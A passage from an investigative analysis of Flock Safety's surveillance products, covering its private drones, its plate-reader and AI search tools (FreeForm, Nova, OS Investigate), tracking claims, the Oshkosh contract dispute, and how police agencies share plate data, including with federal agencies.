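Each dock can cover a radius of about 3.5 miles, or 38 square miles. That is more than three times the land area of Berkeley, and far more than any shop and its car park. Stanley, who works on privacy at the ACLU, sees little problem with the owner of a ranch or a large industrial complex flying drones over their own land, as long as they don't film the neighbours. But he objects to Flock marketing the drones to big shops as a way to follow shoplifters into town, which he thinks is a job for the police.

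A Flock representative described to MIT Technology Review how a shop's security team could launch a drone after seeing shoplifters leave. Shop guards don't generally chase suspects' cars across town, but a drone would let them do something close to it. Flock's promise about calls for service wouldn't restrict them, because it applies to the police product. Flock advertises "full flight logging" for the private version, but its launch announcement doesn't mention a public dashboard, so people under the flight path may have no way to find out who was filming them.

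There is little evidence yet of how businesses use the drones. When DRONELIFE spoke to Flock about the product, several companies had bought it but none had started flying. Flock's figure of more than 200 drone customers does not separate businesses from police.

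## How the records are searched and combined

Oakland's 293 plate readers logged more than 638 million plate reads in 2025, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*. If the city keeps each read for 30 days, officers have about 52 million to search at any time. Flock sells several tools for searching these reads. The table lists the tools roughly in order of reach, from a search for one known car to software that brings in police files and outside data.

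| Tool | What the user enters | Data it consults | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate search | A plate number and a period | Plate reads | Images of the car with times and places, and a heat map |
| Vehicle signature search | Features such as type and colour | Plate reads | Images of cars with those features, and their plates |
| FreeForm | A description in ordinary words | Plate reads for vehicles, video for vehicles and people | Images that resemble the description, or an alert later |
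| Flock911 | Nothing, because an emergency call starts it | Call audio, transcript and location, plus camera and sensor feeds | The live call next to the feeds |
| FlockOS | A search or a place on the map | Plate reads, video, audio alerts, drone feeds and dispatch records | One live dashboard |
| Nova | A search or an incident | Plate reads, police and jail files, public records and open sources | Other records connected with it |

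Each search covers the customer's own cameras and any that other customers have opened to it.

### Plates, vehicle signatures and convoys

In a plate search, the simplest kind, the officer enters a plate number and gets the stored reads of that car, each with a time and place.

An officer who doesn't have a plate number can filter by vehicle signature instead, as police in Providence did when they looked for a grey Nissan. In September 2026, Wired's reporters rebuilt part of Flock's search interface from the code Flock sends to officers' browsers. According to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, the interface has separate tools for vehicle types, colours and features, and displays warnings about possible mistakes.

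Many cars look alike, which limits how well these filters work. In a testimonial on Flock's website, an operator at the Elk Grove police department describes going through 6,000 results to find one car, whereas FreeForm returned three. Flock chose the testimonial, so FreeForm's result is presumably close to a best case.

Other searches depend on how reads relate to one another. SlashGear describes a search for cars that travel together, which Flock's logs call a convoy search. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) introduced two more:

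- Plate Swap Insights finds a plate that has appeared on more than one vehicle in the past 30 days, which can mean that someone stole it.
- Multi-State Insights notifies police when cameras in more than one state have recorded a suspect's vehicle.

Misreads could cause false results in the plate-swap tool. If the software reads a 9 as an 8, it can record one driver's plate number with a picture of another driver's car, which looks the same as a swapped plate.

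### FreeForm

Flock introduced FreeForm in February 2025 as a vehicle search tool. Its press release described the tool as an extension of the software that creates vehicle signatures, with example searches including "white F-150 with a ladder in the back" (Flock Safety, 2025). FreeForm can now search for people too. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* suggests typing "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" or "dark SUV with rear bumper damage".

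FreeForm finds vehicles in plate reads and video, but Flock says it finds people only in video. TechRadar's account of the rebuilt interface supports this. A city with plate readers but no video cameras should therefore get no results when it searches for the man in the cowboy hat, unless another customer shares video with it.

A user can also set a description as an alert, so that the software monitors the enabled feeds and notifies the user when something similar appears. This works like a hotlist, except that a description can match any number of people rather than one plate. If police set an alert for a man in a blue shirt on a busy street, most of the people it flagged would be unrelated to the case.

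In July 2026, Flock Safety's *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security Teams Respond Faster* (2026) described to hospitals a "people search" that works on clothing, visible objects and associated vehicles. In September, Langley confirmed in a letter to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that it is "possible to search for humans" in images from Flock cameras. Crimmins (2026), in *How do you solve a problem like Flock?*, reported this as the company's first admission that its cameras could do so, although Flock had been advertising the feature for months. Crimmins's point that the letter contradicts the denial on Flock's website is better supported. Flock replied that Langley meant its video cameras, not its plate readers.

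### How software matches words to pictures

Computers can't compare a sentence with a photograph directly. Instead, they usually convert both into the same kind of numerical data and measure how similar they are, according to a review of vehicle search methods in *FindVehicle and VehicleFinder* (2023).

Engineers train two neural networks together on a very large set of captioned pictures. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same with text. Training adjusts both networks until each picture's list is similar to the list for its own caption and different from the lists for other captions. The trained networks can then handle descriptions that nobody wrote in advance.

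For example, suppose each list has only two numbers, though real lists usually have hundreds. The description "man in blue shirt" becomes (0.6, 0.8), one picture becomes (0.8, 0.6) and another becomes (0.8, −0.6). To compare the description with a picture, the software multiplies their first numbers together, multiplies their second numbers together and adds the results. The first picture scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the first goes to the top of the results.

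Such a search ranks pictures by similarity, so one will always score highest even if none match. If no man in a blue shirt walked past, the top result might be a woman in a blue coat. The software can return no results only if it has a minimum score, and whoever sets that minimum has to choose between missing real matches and showing false ones.

#### What Flock has disclosed

Flock's product pages describe FreeForm as "powerful AI" and give little detail about the method, but Flock Safety's job advertisement *Staff Machine Learning Scientist* (2025) describes work on "embedding-based retrieval", the technical name for the method above. It names CLIP and SigLIP, two well-known models that match text with images, as examples of what the new employee would adapt. In the first month, the employee would learn the system architecture for "freeform search".

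FreeForm very likely works this way, at least in part. Some entries in search logs from Dunwoody, Georgia, carry the label "objectClass:person", so the software probably first sorts what it detects into classes such as people and vehicles, then compares the description only with pictures in the right class.

Flock's product pages don't give FreeForm's minimum score or error rate. Flock does publish accuracy figures for plate reading, though they may be optimistic. An officer can also easily spot a wrong character on a plate, but may not notice when FreeForm has missed the person they are looking for.

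The method also affects how Flock can limit searches. Older software could find only the features its designers had listed, so they could prevent a search for a feature by leaving it out. Software like CLIP has no such list, so anything visible in the picture may be searchable, including skin colour or a headscarf. Flock therefore has to check what users type.

### Clothing, race and the filter

Police mostly seem to use FreeForm to search for the sort of description a witness might give. The searches 404 Media reviewed include "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Others mention tattoos or particular sports shirts, and some use racial terms.

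Flock launched FreeForm with a moderation policy meant to limit searches to "objective criteria". Because that policy was in place from the start, it must have either permitted racial terms or failed to catch them. Flock later banned these terms. BGR mentioned the ban in June 2026, and in September Flock told Crimmins that it blocks searches related to "race, skin tone, or ethnicity".

One argument against banning searches by race is that witnesses often mention a suspect's race, which can help narrow a search. Under the ban, an officer can still search for men in blue shirts and pick out those of one race from the results. The ban stops the software from doing this sorting, which matters most when a search covers hundreds of cameras and returns more people than an officer would look through by hand.

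The best evidence on how the filter works comes from Dunwoody. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, a post on an activist website that collects police search logs, covers 606 searches of the city's cameras between August and December 2025. An organisation listed as "Flock Intelligence" ran them, about 80% of them with FreeForm. For many of the descriptions, the site shows what the filter did:

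| Result | Examples of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Allowed | "white t-shirt", "yellow backpack", "vehicle with a Falcons logo" |
| Warned, but allowed | "vehicle with trump bumper sticker", "american flag", a pink ribbon sticker |
| Blocked | "car with two occupants", "crazy looking car" |

The filter let users search for a driver's politics after a warning, but blocked searches for the number of people in the car. A search for a German shepherd in the back of a pickup truck also triggered a warning, although Jalopnik noted that Flock had used a dog in a truck bed as an example of a good search.

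Many of the organisation's searches look like attempts to find out what the filter would stop. The organisation first appears in Dunwoody's logs in August 2025, the same month that Flock announced a natural-language search product named Flock Intelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). 404 Media's *Flock* topic page describes similar searches, including "Star of David", that Flock ran under the name of a made-up police department, apparently to demonstrate what officers shouldn't search for. Partly because searches for armoured trucks recurred every month, HaveIBeenFlocked raises the possibility that employees were selling information to criminals, but testing the filter seems a better explanation.

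If Flock's staff ran the Dunwoody searches, they are good evidence of how the filter behaved in late 2025 but poor evidence of what police look for. They also don't show whether the ban on searching by race works, because none of the descriptions the site quotes mentions race. The public has only Flock's assurance that it does. An outside tester could check the ban in an afternoon by entering a few hundred racial terms, including misspellings, slang and Spanish words.

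### Flock911, FlockOS and Nova

The remaining tools in the table matter less for finding a picture than for what they put next to it.

Flock911 lets officers listen live to emergency calls on their way to the scene. Flock Safety's *Product Hub* says they can also see calls from neighbouring jurisdictions. This could save minutes when someone reports a crash just over a city boundary, but it also means that a caller's voice and location may reach officers in a town the caller didn't contact.

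FlockOS collects the feeds. Flock Safety's *AI Video Search for Retail Theft Investigations* lists public and private video, dispatch records and the police department's own case files among the sources FlockOS can connect. FlockOS also accepts equipment from other manufacturers, so a city that wants to know what it can show has to count every connected camera, not just the ones the city leases from Flock. The subscription allows unlimited users.

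Nova searches the widest range of records beyond camera data. If a plate reader records a car near a burglary and the plate leads to a registered owner, Nova can search the department's reports for that name, find an old arrest in the jail records, and add public records and open-source material such as social media posts. Police could already look up these records, but before such software an officer had to search each system separately, which gave officers some reason not to do it for every car on the street.

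SlashGear reports that Flock decided to leave breached data, which is records that hackers have stolen and leaked, out of Nova. Such records can include a company's customer files. Including them would have let police see information that people had given to a shop or an app and that became public only through a crime.

The decision is welcome, but it removes only one source. Stanley and Yu (2026) write in *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* that Flock plans to connect its system to commercial data brokers that offer "people lookup". Brokers legally sell much of what a leaked customer file would contain, including addresses and phone numbers, so the decision may make little practical difference to someone whose plate an officer looks up.

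### OS Investigate

All the tools described so far require the user to start with a plate, a description, a call or an incident. In August 2026, Wired reported that Flock had built one that doesn't, called OS Investigate (formerly Nightshift). Police can use it to search for people or vehicles whose movements fit a pattern.

Wired's reporters and an independent security researcher known as Buchodi rebuilt the interface of Flock's AI tool from code they found through Flock's login pages, according to Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. They had no access to the working tool. They could see the ready-made prompts Flock offers officers but not the instructions Flock gives the AI model or the checks that run on its servers, so the real system may reject some of these prompts.

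The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* summarises what Wired found. Nineteen of the prompts look for patterns, and 14 of those need no plate, name or physical description. The officer supplies a place, a period and a behaviour. For example:

- One prompt looks for likely witnesses by listing the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days.
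- Another lists vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days.
- A third finds people arrested more than twice in two years, maps their homes and orders a "workup" on three of them.

The tool can build a workup, which is a file on one person, from plate reads, case files, arrest records, emergency dispatch logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. It can link a plate to a name, address, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts.

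The witness prompt would mostly list people who live in the neighbourhood, since their cars pass the cameras every day. It makes sense to look for witnesses among them, but police could also use the list for other purposes. The prompt would work less well in a city that deletes plate reads after seven days, because half of the 14-day period would be missing.

The shop prompt is harder to defend. It would match thieves who go from shop to shop, but also couriers and Christmas shoppers. Unless the camera is at the entrance to a car park, its records don't show whether a car stopped at the shops or drove past. There are far more shoppers than professional thieves, so nearly everyone on the list would be innocent.

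Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, told Wired that officers could use the tool to fish for crimes, and that the wording of a request affects the answer. An officer who tells the AI to find criminal patterns, instead of asking whether there are any, invites it to find some. The worry is reasonable because language models tend to answer as if the assumptions in a question are true.

Flock told Wired that OS Investigate is still in limited testing with a few police agencies and could change before others get it. The company did not dispute the features Wired described. It also described the tool as separate from its plate reader product, but the tool searches plate reads, so the separation can only be in how Flock sells it.

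Flock Safety's job advertisement *Staff AI Systems Engineer* described the product as a research assistant that automates "the tedious, repetitive steps" of a case. Some of the prompts fit that description, such as one that takes a known plate and finds vehicles seen near it. The 14 that start without a suspect do not, because they produce suspects. Nobody outside the test yet knows how often those suspects are the right ones.

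### Can Flock track a car over time?

Flock has long denied that its system tracks anyone. In an undated set of answers for the media, it wrote that its cameras "cannot follow or track vehicles once they leave the camera's view" and that the company "doesn't mark specific locations of where people have been".

The first statement is true of a single plate reader, but a city has many of them. Here are the reads of one imaginary car on one day:

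| Time | Camera | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 07:42 | Oak Lane, estate entrance | Leaving |
| 07:51 | Main Street bridge | East |
| 07:58 | Hospital Road | East |
| 16:06 | Hospital Road | West |
| 16:20 | Church Street | North |
| 17:35 | Church Street | South |
| 17:49 | Oak Lane, estate entrance | Entering |

Each row records a single moment, but in order the rows show the car's route. The car left the estate, spent about eight hours somewhere beyond Hospital Road, then spent more than an hour north of Church Street before coming home. If the Hospital Road trip repeats every weekday, the driver probably works at the hospital. If the Church Street trip happens only on Tuesdays, an officer can find out which group meets there that day, which might be a choir or a support group for alcoholics.

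The route has gaps. The cameras don't show where the car parked, and somebody else may have been driving. A GPS tracker would give a better record, but police can learn where someone lives and works without one.

#### The Oshkosh dispute

In April 2026 the city council of Oshkosh, Wisconsin, was deciding whether to keep its Flock cameras. A council member asked whether the system could combine images of one vehicle into a heat map of its movements. Flock's representative answered "no, that is not available", according to Fox 96.9. The council then voted 5–2 to keep the cameras for another year, WHBY reported.

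The answer was wrong. Oshkosh's police already used the system, and the next morning staff told their chief, Dean Smith, that it did make heat maps. In NBC 26's *Oshkosh rescinds Flock Safety contract after heatmap tracking concerns*, a council member explains that the map shows which cameras someone passes most often. The council held a special meeting that day and unanimously reversed its decision, according to NBC 26's *False statements prompt Oshkosh council to cancel Flock contract*. Smith said his department still supported using surveillance cameras.

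Before the second vote, Flock first responded that activists had "misinterpreted and weaponized" its statements. *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* (Marlow and Stanley, 2026) reports that the company later admitted that the system produces a heat map of where cameras have taken "point-in-time images" of a vehicle over a period of up to a month. Flock called the dispute "a minor nuance" and complained that the city had given it no chance to explain.

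Marlow and Stanley call the original answer a lie. The evidence shows that the answer was false, but not that the speaker knew it was. They identify the speaker as Flock's chief information security officer, who might not know every screen an investigator uses. But Flock sent this person to answer the council's questions, and the error doesn't seem minor, because the council member had asked about one specific feature that did exist.

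Oshkosh caught the mistake within a day because its own officers knew the software. A city buying Flock for the first time would have nobody to correct the salesperson. It should ask Flock to demonstrate a search for a council member's car, with that member's permission, rather than rely on the salesperson's answer.

#### What is left of the claim

Flock correctly distinguishes a series of images from continuous tracking, but that distinction doesn't support the broader claim, which BGR quotes, that the tools "cannot" be used to track vehicles "over time". A month-long map of one car's appearances is tracking over time in the ordinary sense of the words. Flock uses the words in that sense in its own advertising. It tells hospitals that searches across connected cameras can help them "identify vehicle movement patterns", and that FreeForm helped a security team "track a reported threat across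 the property in real time".

The claim is closer to the truth for people on foot. Pedestrians have no number plates, so police have to link their appearances by clothing, which people change. Flock has been trying to automate some of this work. *Staff ML Engineer, Multi-Target Multi-Camera*, a Flock Safety job advertisement, seeks someone to build systems for "tracking people, vehicles, or other objects across multiple cameras". This is evidence that Flock wanted such systems, but not that it has finished one. The advertisement also describes taking Flock "beyond single-camera capabilities", which suggests that its software could not yet follow a person from one camera to the next when the company was hiring.

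## How police agencies share plate reads

A town that leases ten plate readers may be able to search plate reads from tens of thousands, because other police departments share theirs. No legislature or council voted on the network as a whole. Marlow (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* that the network grew unnoticed because companies mostly sell plate readers to one local police department at a time. A council that approves ten cameras is usually thinking about its own streets, but its vote can also add those cameras to a national database.

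### The sharing settings

Each police customer has an administrator who chooses which other agencies can search its plate reads. Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement signed by Langley, describes these options:

| Setting | Who else can search the agency's plate reads |
|---|---|
| No sharing | Nobody |
| One-to-one sharing | Each agency the administrator names |
| Radius | Every agency within a chosen distance, such as 10 miles |
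| Statewide | Agencies in the same state |
| National lookup | Participating agencies across the country, by complete plate number only |

An agency can stop sharing at any time. One-to-one sharing seems to work separately in each direction. *The Platform*, a critical article by van Pelt on HaveIBeenFlocked, describes a Flock training video in which a police department's dashboard has a separate list of networks "Shared with me". A town could therefore share its plate reads with a neighboring town without getting access to that town's reads.

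A department that joins national lookup can search the cameras of other departments that have "also opted in", and must let them search its own. An investigation in Arizona found that Flock has also let some agencies search even though they have no Flock cameras to share.

Restricting national lookup to complete plate numbers is a safeguard, because an officer who knows only that the suspect drove a dark SUV can't search the whole country for dark SUVs. But one-to-one links don't appear to have this restriction, and a department can have hundreds of them.

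According to Van Pelt's figures from Dunwoody, Georgia, one user of the police department's system searched for a blue Honda sedan across 892 networks in 2025. Each network is one customer's set of cameras. The same user's search for a plate number in March covered 6,350 networks. The user was a Flock executive, not a police officer, but the figures fit Flock's account that only a complete plate number can be searched nationwide. Still, 892 networks is a lot for a search by description, so a city that leaves national lookup but keeps its one-to-one links may still be searchable from much of the country.

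### One search across 83,000 cameras

In May 2025 the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras for one woman's car. A national search of this kind works as follows:

1. The officer enters the complete plate number and chooses the nationwide search.
2. The officer gives a reason, without which the search won't run. The reason in Johnson County was "had an abortion, search for female", according to 404 Media.
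3. Flock's software works out which agencies have opened their cameras to the officer's agency, and looks for the plate in their stored reads.
4. The officer sees the matching images, with times and places.
5. The software adds the search and its reason to the audit log of every agency whose cameras it covered.

When police in Texas search plate reads through national lookup, officers in Ohio or Oregon don't get a request to approve or refuse. Their agencies gave permission when they joined national lookup, and Flock pulls customers' plate reads onto its own servers, according to the ACLU of Maine.

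If the 83,000 cameras each made 5,500 reads a day, Flock's recent average, and kept them for 30 days, the search covered nearly 14 billion plate reads, almost all of them from the vehicles of people with no connection to the case.

The public knows about the search only because of the fifth step. A nationwide search leaves a record with thousands of agencies, so someone who requests one town's logs can find out what a deputy in another state typed. The search could therefore become public without the Johnson County sheriff's office releasing anything.

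#### What the search was for

According to the sheriff's account, which Flock reported in June 2025, a family called for help because a relative had given herself an abortion and run away, and they feared she was hurt. Deputies ran the broadest search they could, and she turned up safe in Dallas a couple of days later. By this account, she was a missing person who was never under criminal investigation and never charged.

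Flock adopted the sheriff's account and called the reporting on the case "purposefully misleading". It also said it had audited all searches on its plate readers and found "not a single credible case" of police using them to locate vulnerable women seeking healthcare.

Court records that EFF and 404 Media later obtained, including a detective's sworn statement, however, show that deputies had opened a "death investigation" concerning the fetus. They asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman, and prosecutors told them state law did not allow it.

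The sheriff's claim that the woman was never under criminal investigation is very hard to reconcile with a request to prosecutors about charging her. The detective's sworn statement is better evidence than the sheriff's answer to a reporter. Some of the sheriff's account may still be true, since deputies can worry about a woman's health and investigate her at the same time, and a search for a car looks the same in either case.

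When Flock audited the search, which had the word "abortion" in the reason field, it asked the agency that ran the search for an explanation and believed the answer. Such an audit seems unlikely to catch a search with a less candid reason.

### How federal agents get plate reads

Federal agents have had three ways to get plate reads from local cameras. A city can block some of them more easily than others.

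#### The 2025 pilots

In his statement of 19 June 2025, Langley wrote that cooperation with federal authorities on immigration was "a local decision" and not Flock's. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had begun a trial of Flock access almost six weeks earlier. Van Pelt quotes a later Flock post that dates the trial from 9 May to 24 August 2025.

Langley (2025) disclosed the trials in *Ensuring Local Compliance*, two months after his statement. He wrote that Flock had run "limited pilots" with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) to help them fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution. He said Flock had paused all federal pilots and that some of its public statements had "inadvertently" been inaccurate.

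He also admitted that Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users. This suggests that administrators had no simple way to share with police in other states without also sharing with federal agents.

The Illinois Secretary of State's office audited Flock's system in August 2025. It found that Flock had broken state law by letting U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) access Illinois plate data through national lookup, according to a police oversight board's report published by the City of Berkeley (2026).

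The June statement had "Federal Cooperation" in its title, so the active federal pilot was a serious omission. Langley may not have known about the pilot when he signed the statement. Even so, a city that relied on it would have misunderstood who could search its cameras.

#### Local officers who search for federal agents

A federal agent without a Flock account can ask a local officer to run a search. Based on the reasons officers entered, 404 Media counted more than 4,000 searches that local police had run for federal authorities. According to the ACLU of Maine, officers ran many of these searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), including the division that carries out deportations. Emails from police departments in Oregon also describe informal help to ICE.

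The count is probably too low, because it includes only searches in which the officer mentioned a federal agency or purpose. It would miss a search if the officer typed only "investigation" as the reason. Such vague reasons may also have become more common. Van Pelt reports that a police bulletin, which an FBI supervisor forwarded in December 2025, advised officers to keep their reasons "as vague as permissible".

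Not all of this work concerns immigration. Langley cites police in Taylor, Michigan, who worked with HSI on an online child sex trafficking case and arrested seven people. A city that wants to allow searches for trafficking cases but not for deportations can't easily do so, because both come from a local police account.

Task forces make it even harder to separate local from federal use. A task force officer works under a federal agency but keeps a local employer, and may keep a local Flock account. Van Pelt describes a December 2025 criminal complaint in which an investigator from the Harris County Sheriff's Office in Texas, assigned to an FBI task force, swore that he had searched Flock for two cars. An officer later showed a suspect Flock images of both cars at the FBI's Houston office.

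The audit logs don't show these searches under the investigator's name, but they do show 167 searches of the two plates by other local officers in November 2025. Van Pelt suggests that the investigator used someone else's account or had access to Flock that the logs don't record, but says the sworn statement may also be loosely worded. To an outsider, the last explanation seems the most likely, since investigators often describe a team's work as their own. In each case, a city that checked its log for federal users would have found only local police.

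#### One-to-one agreements with federal customers

After the pilots, Flock gave federal agencies their own user category and promised to keep them out of statewide and national lookup. A federal agency that buys Flock's software can still search a city's cameras if the city agrees to a one-to-one link. Flock labels requests for these links as federal.

In August 2025 Flock said it had no contract with any agency in the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP and ICE. That statement did not cover other federal agencies, such as the FBI, which is part of the Department of Justice. Flock stopped offering federal pilot programs but, as van Pelt points out, did not stop selling to federal customers.

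A city can control this route more easily than the other two because requests labeled as federal need an administrator's approval. But the administrator may approve a request without telling the council, and the label doesn't stop a local officer from passing on what he finds.

West Virginia legislators asked Flock about security, accuracy and data sharing, but the company sidestepped most of their concerns, according to Culvyhouse (2026), in *Flock Safety faces scrutiny from lawmakers over dodged questions*. Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, appeared before them by video on 9 November 2026. Langley had put Haley in charge of fixing sharing after the pilots.

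McElhinny (2026) reports in *Flock representatives go under legislative spotlight again* that much of the hour-and-a-half discussion was about who has access to the data and where the images go. Haley believed that Flock had 10 or 11 customers in the state, but he did not know how many cameras they had and offered to find out. A legislature that wants to know which federal agencies have links to local cameras would probably do better to ask each police department for a copy of its sharing settings.

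#### Does ICE have direct access?

In January 2026 Flock wrote that "ICE does not have direct access to Flock cameras, systems, or data". This may well have been true at the time, since Flock had ended its pilots months earlier and van Pelt's logs show no ICE account searching local cameras in 2026.

That answer was incomplete, because HSI is a branch of ICE. If HSI could run searches during its pilot, as CBP could, then part of ICE had direct access in 2025.

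The word "direct" also leaves out the searches that local officers run for ICE. To a driver ICE wants to find, it makes no difference whether a federal agent or a sheriff's deputy types in the plate. A city can order its own officers not to run searches for ICE, but it can't order officers in the thousands of other agencies on national lookup. A city that wants to keep its plate reads from ICE therefore has to consider whom those agencies work with, as well as whether ICE has an account.

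### Cities that shared more than they knew

Flock told NPR that each customer has "sole authority" to decide whether, when and with which agencies to share its data. The same report, carried by Michigan Public (2026), found that many city officials learned only afterwards that they had been sharing data more widely than they realized, including with federal agencies.

#### Mountain View

In Mountain View, California, a police audit found that federal agencies had searched data from one intersection camera between August and November 2024 through a nationwide search setting. The police said that Flock had turned the setting on without their permission or knowledge. The city then suspended its whole Flock system.

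Some summaries of the audit put the number of federal agencies at more than 250. That seems too high and may include state and local agencies. Even a much smaller number would be serious, because the city had believed the number was zero.

DeFlock The USA's *Who Can See Your Plate Data?* (2026) is weak evidence about Mountain View, since the site says it has not verified the details. But it reasonably points out that the sharing settings are often in menus that elected officials and even police chiefs rarely review line by line. A council can vote to ban federal sharing and never learn that the settings still allow it.

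The case is also a problem for Flock's claim that customers have "sole authority". If the police are right, someone at Flock changed a setting that only the customer was supposed to control. Otherwise, a Silicon Valley police department misunderstood its own settings for months, and departments with less technical help could make the same mistake.

#### Arizona

*Arizona Law Enforcement Quietly Tapped Flock’s National Database Through No-Cost Deals* (Markovich, 2026) reports that at least eight Arizona police agencies searched Flock's network without a paid contract. They ran more than 110,000 searches over roughly four years. Some got access through free agreements with Flock and others through another agency. Officials said that in some cases Flock had approached them with the offer.

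Phoenix accounted for more than 100,000 of the searches. Its police chief signed a memorandum of understanding with Flock in June 2021, and the agreement never went before the city council. The police already had plate readers from Motorola Solutions and access to that company's national lookup tool. An estimated 200 or more officers used Flock, so they averaged up to 500 searches each. Over four years, 100,000 searches is about 70 a day.

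Phoenix chose not to renew the agreement in the summer of 2026, but its officers kept searching for months after it expired. A city spokesperson said Flock had been slow to remove the department's access but had since done so.

Markovich found these agencies by checking which Arizona agencies in the search logs on HaveIBeenFlocked had no Flock camera contract, then asking them how they had gained access. This method is sound for showing that the access existed, but the total is likely a significant undercount because the site has logs from only a fraction of the agencies that use Flock. The count doesn't show that any of the searches were improper.

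It does show that councils had no say. A city council normally has to approve a contract that costs money, so residents get at least one public meeting about the cameras. A free agreement can skip that step. State senator Lauren Kuby called the deals a "massive loophole".

The deals also change the arrangement other cities agreed to when they joined national lookup, which Flock presented as a network of departments that had all opted in to share their cameras. Phoenix had no Flock cameras to share, so its officers could search plate reads from other cities, while its own residents' cars entered Flock's database only when they passed someone else's camera. Those cameras can include ones that businesses and community groups have opened to police.

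### State limits on sharing

California has the best-known limits on sharing. A state law in force since 2016 lets a public agency share plate reader data only with other public agencies, which it defines as the state, its cities, its counties and their subdivisions. This definition excludes Nevada police and FBI agents. Langley wrote in June 2025 that California does not "allow any sharing across state borders".

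The law is older than Flock, but the company switched off national lookup for California only in March 2025. An email that Flock Safety (2026) sent to California agencies in February 2026 acknowledges that out-of-state sharing "occurred in some communities" before then, and that clearer guidance and stronger safeguards would have helped. The email gives these dates for the changes:

| Date | Change for California agencies |
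|---|---|
| March 2025 | Flock disabled national lookup |
| June 2025 | Flock blocked new links with out-of-state agencies and revoked remaining ones "with customer consent" |
| July 2025 | Flock began blocking searches with certain words about immigration and reproductive healthcare |
| December 2025 | Flock required an offence type for every search |

Flock now says that California agencies can't link with out-of-state or federal agencies, even by mistake, and that Flock can't enable such links either. A technical block like this would have prevented what happened in Mountain View. It is much better than a written policy because it works even if people forget the rules.

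Flock says it handled the old links "with customer consent", but it doesn't say what happened if a customer refused. Some departments may have wanted to keep sharing, since California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 over what Berkeley's oversight board describes as systematic illegal sharing with federal agencies. The block also can't stop a California officer from looking up a car and phoning a colleague in Nevada with the result.

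Since 2024, Illinois law has barred out-of-state police from searching Illinois cameras in cases involving immigration offences, abortion or gender-affirming care. Flock first asked outside agencies to promise on a form that they would comply. Some of them later entered forbidden reasons for their searches anyway, and in June 2025 Flock added a filter that excludes Illinois cameras from searches containing certain words.

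The filter would have kept the Johnson County search out of Illinois because the deputy typed "abortion", but not if he had typed "missing person". It is therefore less likely to stop an officer who knows which terms it blocks.

#### Filtering by offence

The offence types that Flock introduced in California come from the categories US police use to report crimes to the FBI. Once every search has an offence type, software can block searches by category as well as by word. Flock announced offence filtering in August 2026. *Flock Safety to tighten surveillance rules, audit checks following backlash* (Stoddard, 2026) reports that the company intended this and other changes to quell privacy concerns and address documented abuses.

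This could be a useful compromise. Many residents would let police in another state search local cameras for a kidnapped child, but not for someone with an unpaid fine. If a city can only choose who may search, it has to accept or refuse both kinds of search.

Filtering by offence should reduce searches for minor matters, but the officer who runs the search also picks the offence. In Johnson County, deputies could have labelled the same search as a missing-person case or a death investigation, and either label sounds serious enough to pass most filters. Filtering will be less effective against officers who have a reason to hide what they are doing, unless someone compares the label with the case file.

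More state laws are likely. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Facing backlash, Flock calls for state rules on its cameras* that Flock expects a large number of bills in 2027 and agrees that further safeguards are needed. Clear state rules would benefit Flock by shifting some of the blame for sharing decisions from the company to legislatures.

### The police case for sharing

The argument for sharing is that criminals and missing people don't stay within city limits. A burglar may live two towns from the houses he robs, and someone who abducts a child may be in another state within hours. If each department could search only its own cameras, police looking for a car that left the city would have to phone every department along its possible routes and ask each to search.

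The clearest examples of sharing helping an investigation come from Phoenix, where police had no Flock cameras of their own and relied entirely on reads from other owners' cameras. The city's spokesperson told Markovich that officers had used Flock to identify suspects accused of shooting a police officer and to locate a suspect in a shooting outside the city.

Phoenix police might have solved the cases without Flock. They also had Motorola's cameras and national lookup, along with ordinary detective work, and the spokesperson didn't say how much the Flock images contributed. Still, a recent location for the suspect's car is valuable in the hours after a shooting.

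Flock's national figures are less helpful for judging how much sharing adds. A company representative told West Virginia lawmakers in August 2026 that police solve about 2,800 crimes a day with Flock, or about a million a year, according to the West Virginia Legislature (2026). That figure doesn't separate crimes solved with a department's own cameras from those that needed another agency's, or show how many police would have solved without Flock.

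The case for sharing plate reads with neighbouring police is stronger than the case for sharing them with every agency. Police in the next town are likely to need a city's cameras often, and they usually know the city's police and follow the same state law. A department a thousand miles away will rarely need the cameras, and the city has little idea how that department's officers behave. Sharing within a set radius would cover cases such as a burglar who comes from two towns away. For rare cases such as an abduction across state lines, a city could use national lookup limited to a few serious offences, if Flock's new filter allows it.

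Police have also had their own reasons to share less. Every search appears in other agencies' logs, so a records request in another state can make a department's searches public. Van Pelt reports that in December 2025, after such logs had appeared online, Flock advised customers to consider temporarily switching from national to statewide lookup. The bulletin that the FBI supervisor forwarded that month recommended sharing only within the state, or cutting off agencies that release their logs. If departments can manage without national lookup for a while to keep their searches private, it is probably less essential to everyday police work than its supporters suggest.

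## What private customers see, and what they pass to police

Shops lease many of the plate readers at car park entrances, and residents' associations lease many of those at the gates of housing estates. The customer that leases a camera can search its plate reads and decides whether police can search them too. A city council can restrict its own police cameras, but it has no control over those at a local hardware store.

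### Who the private customers are

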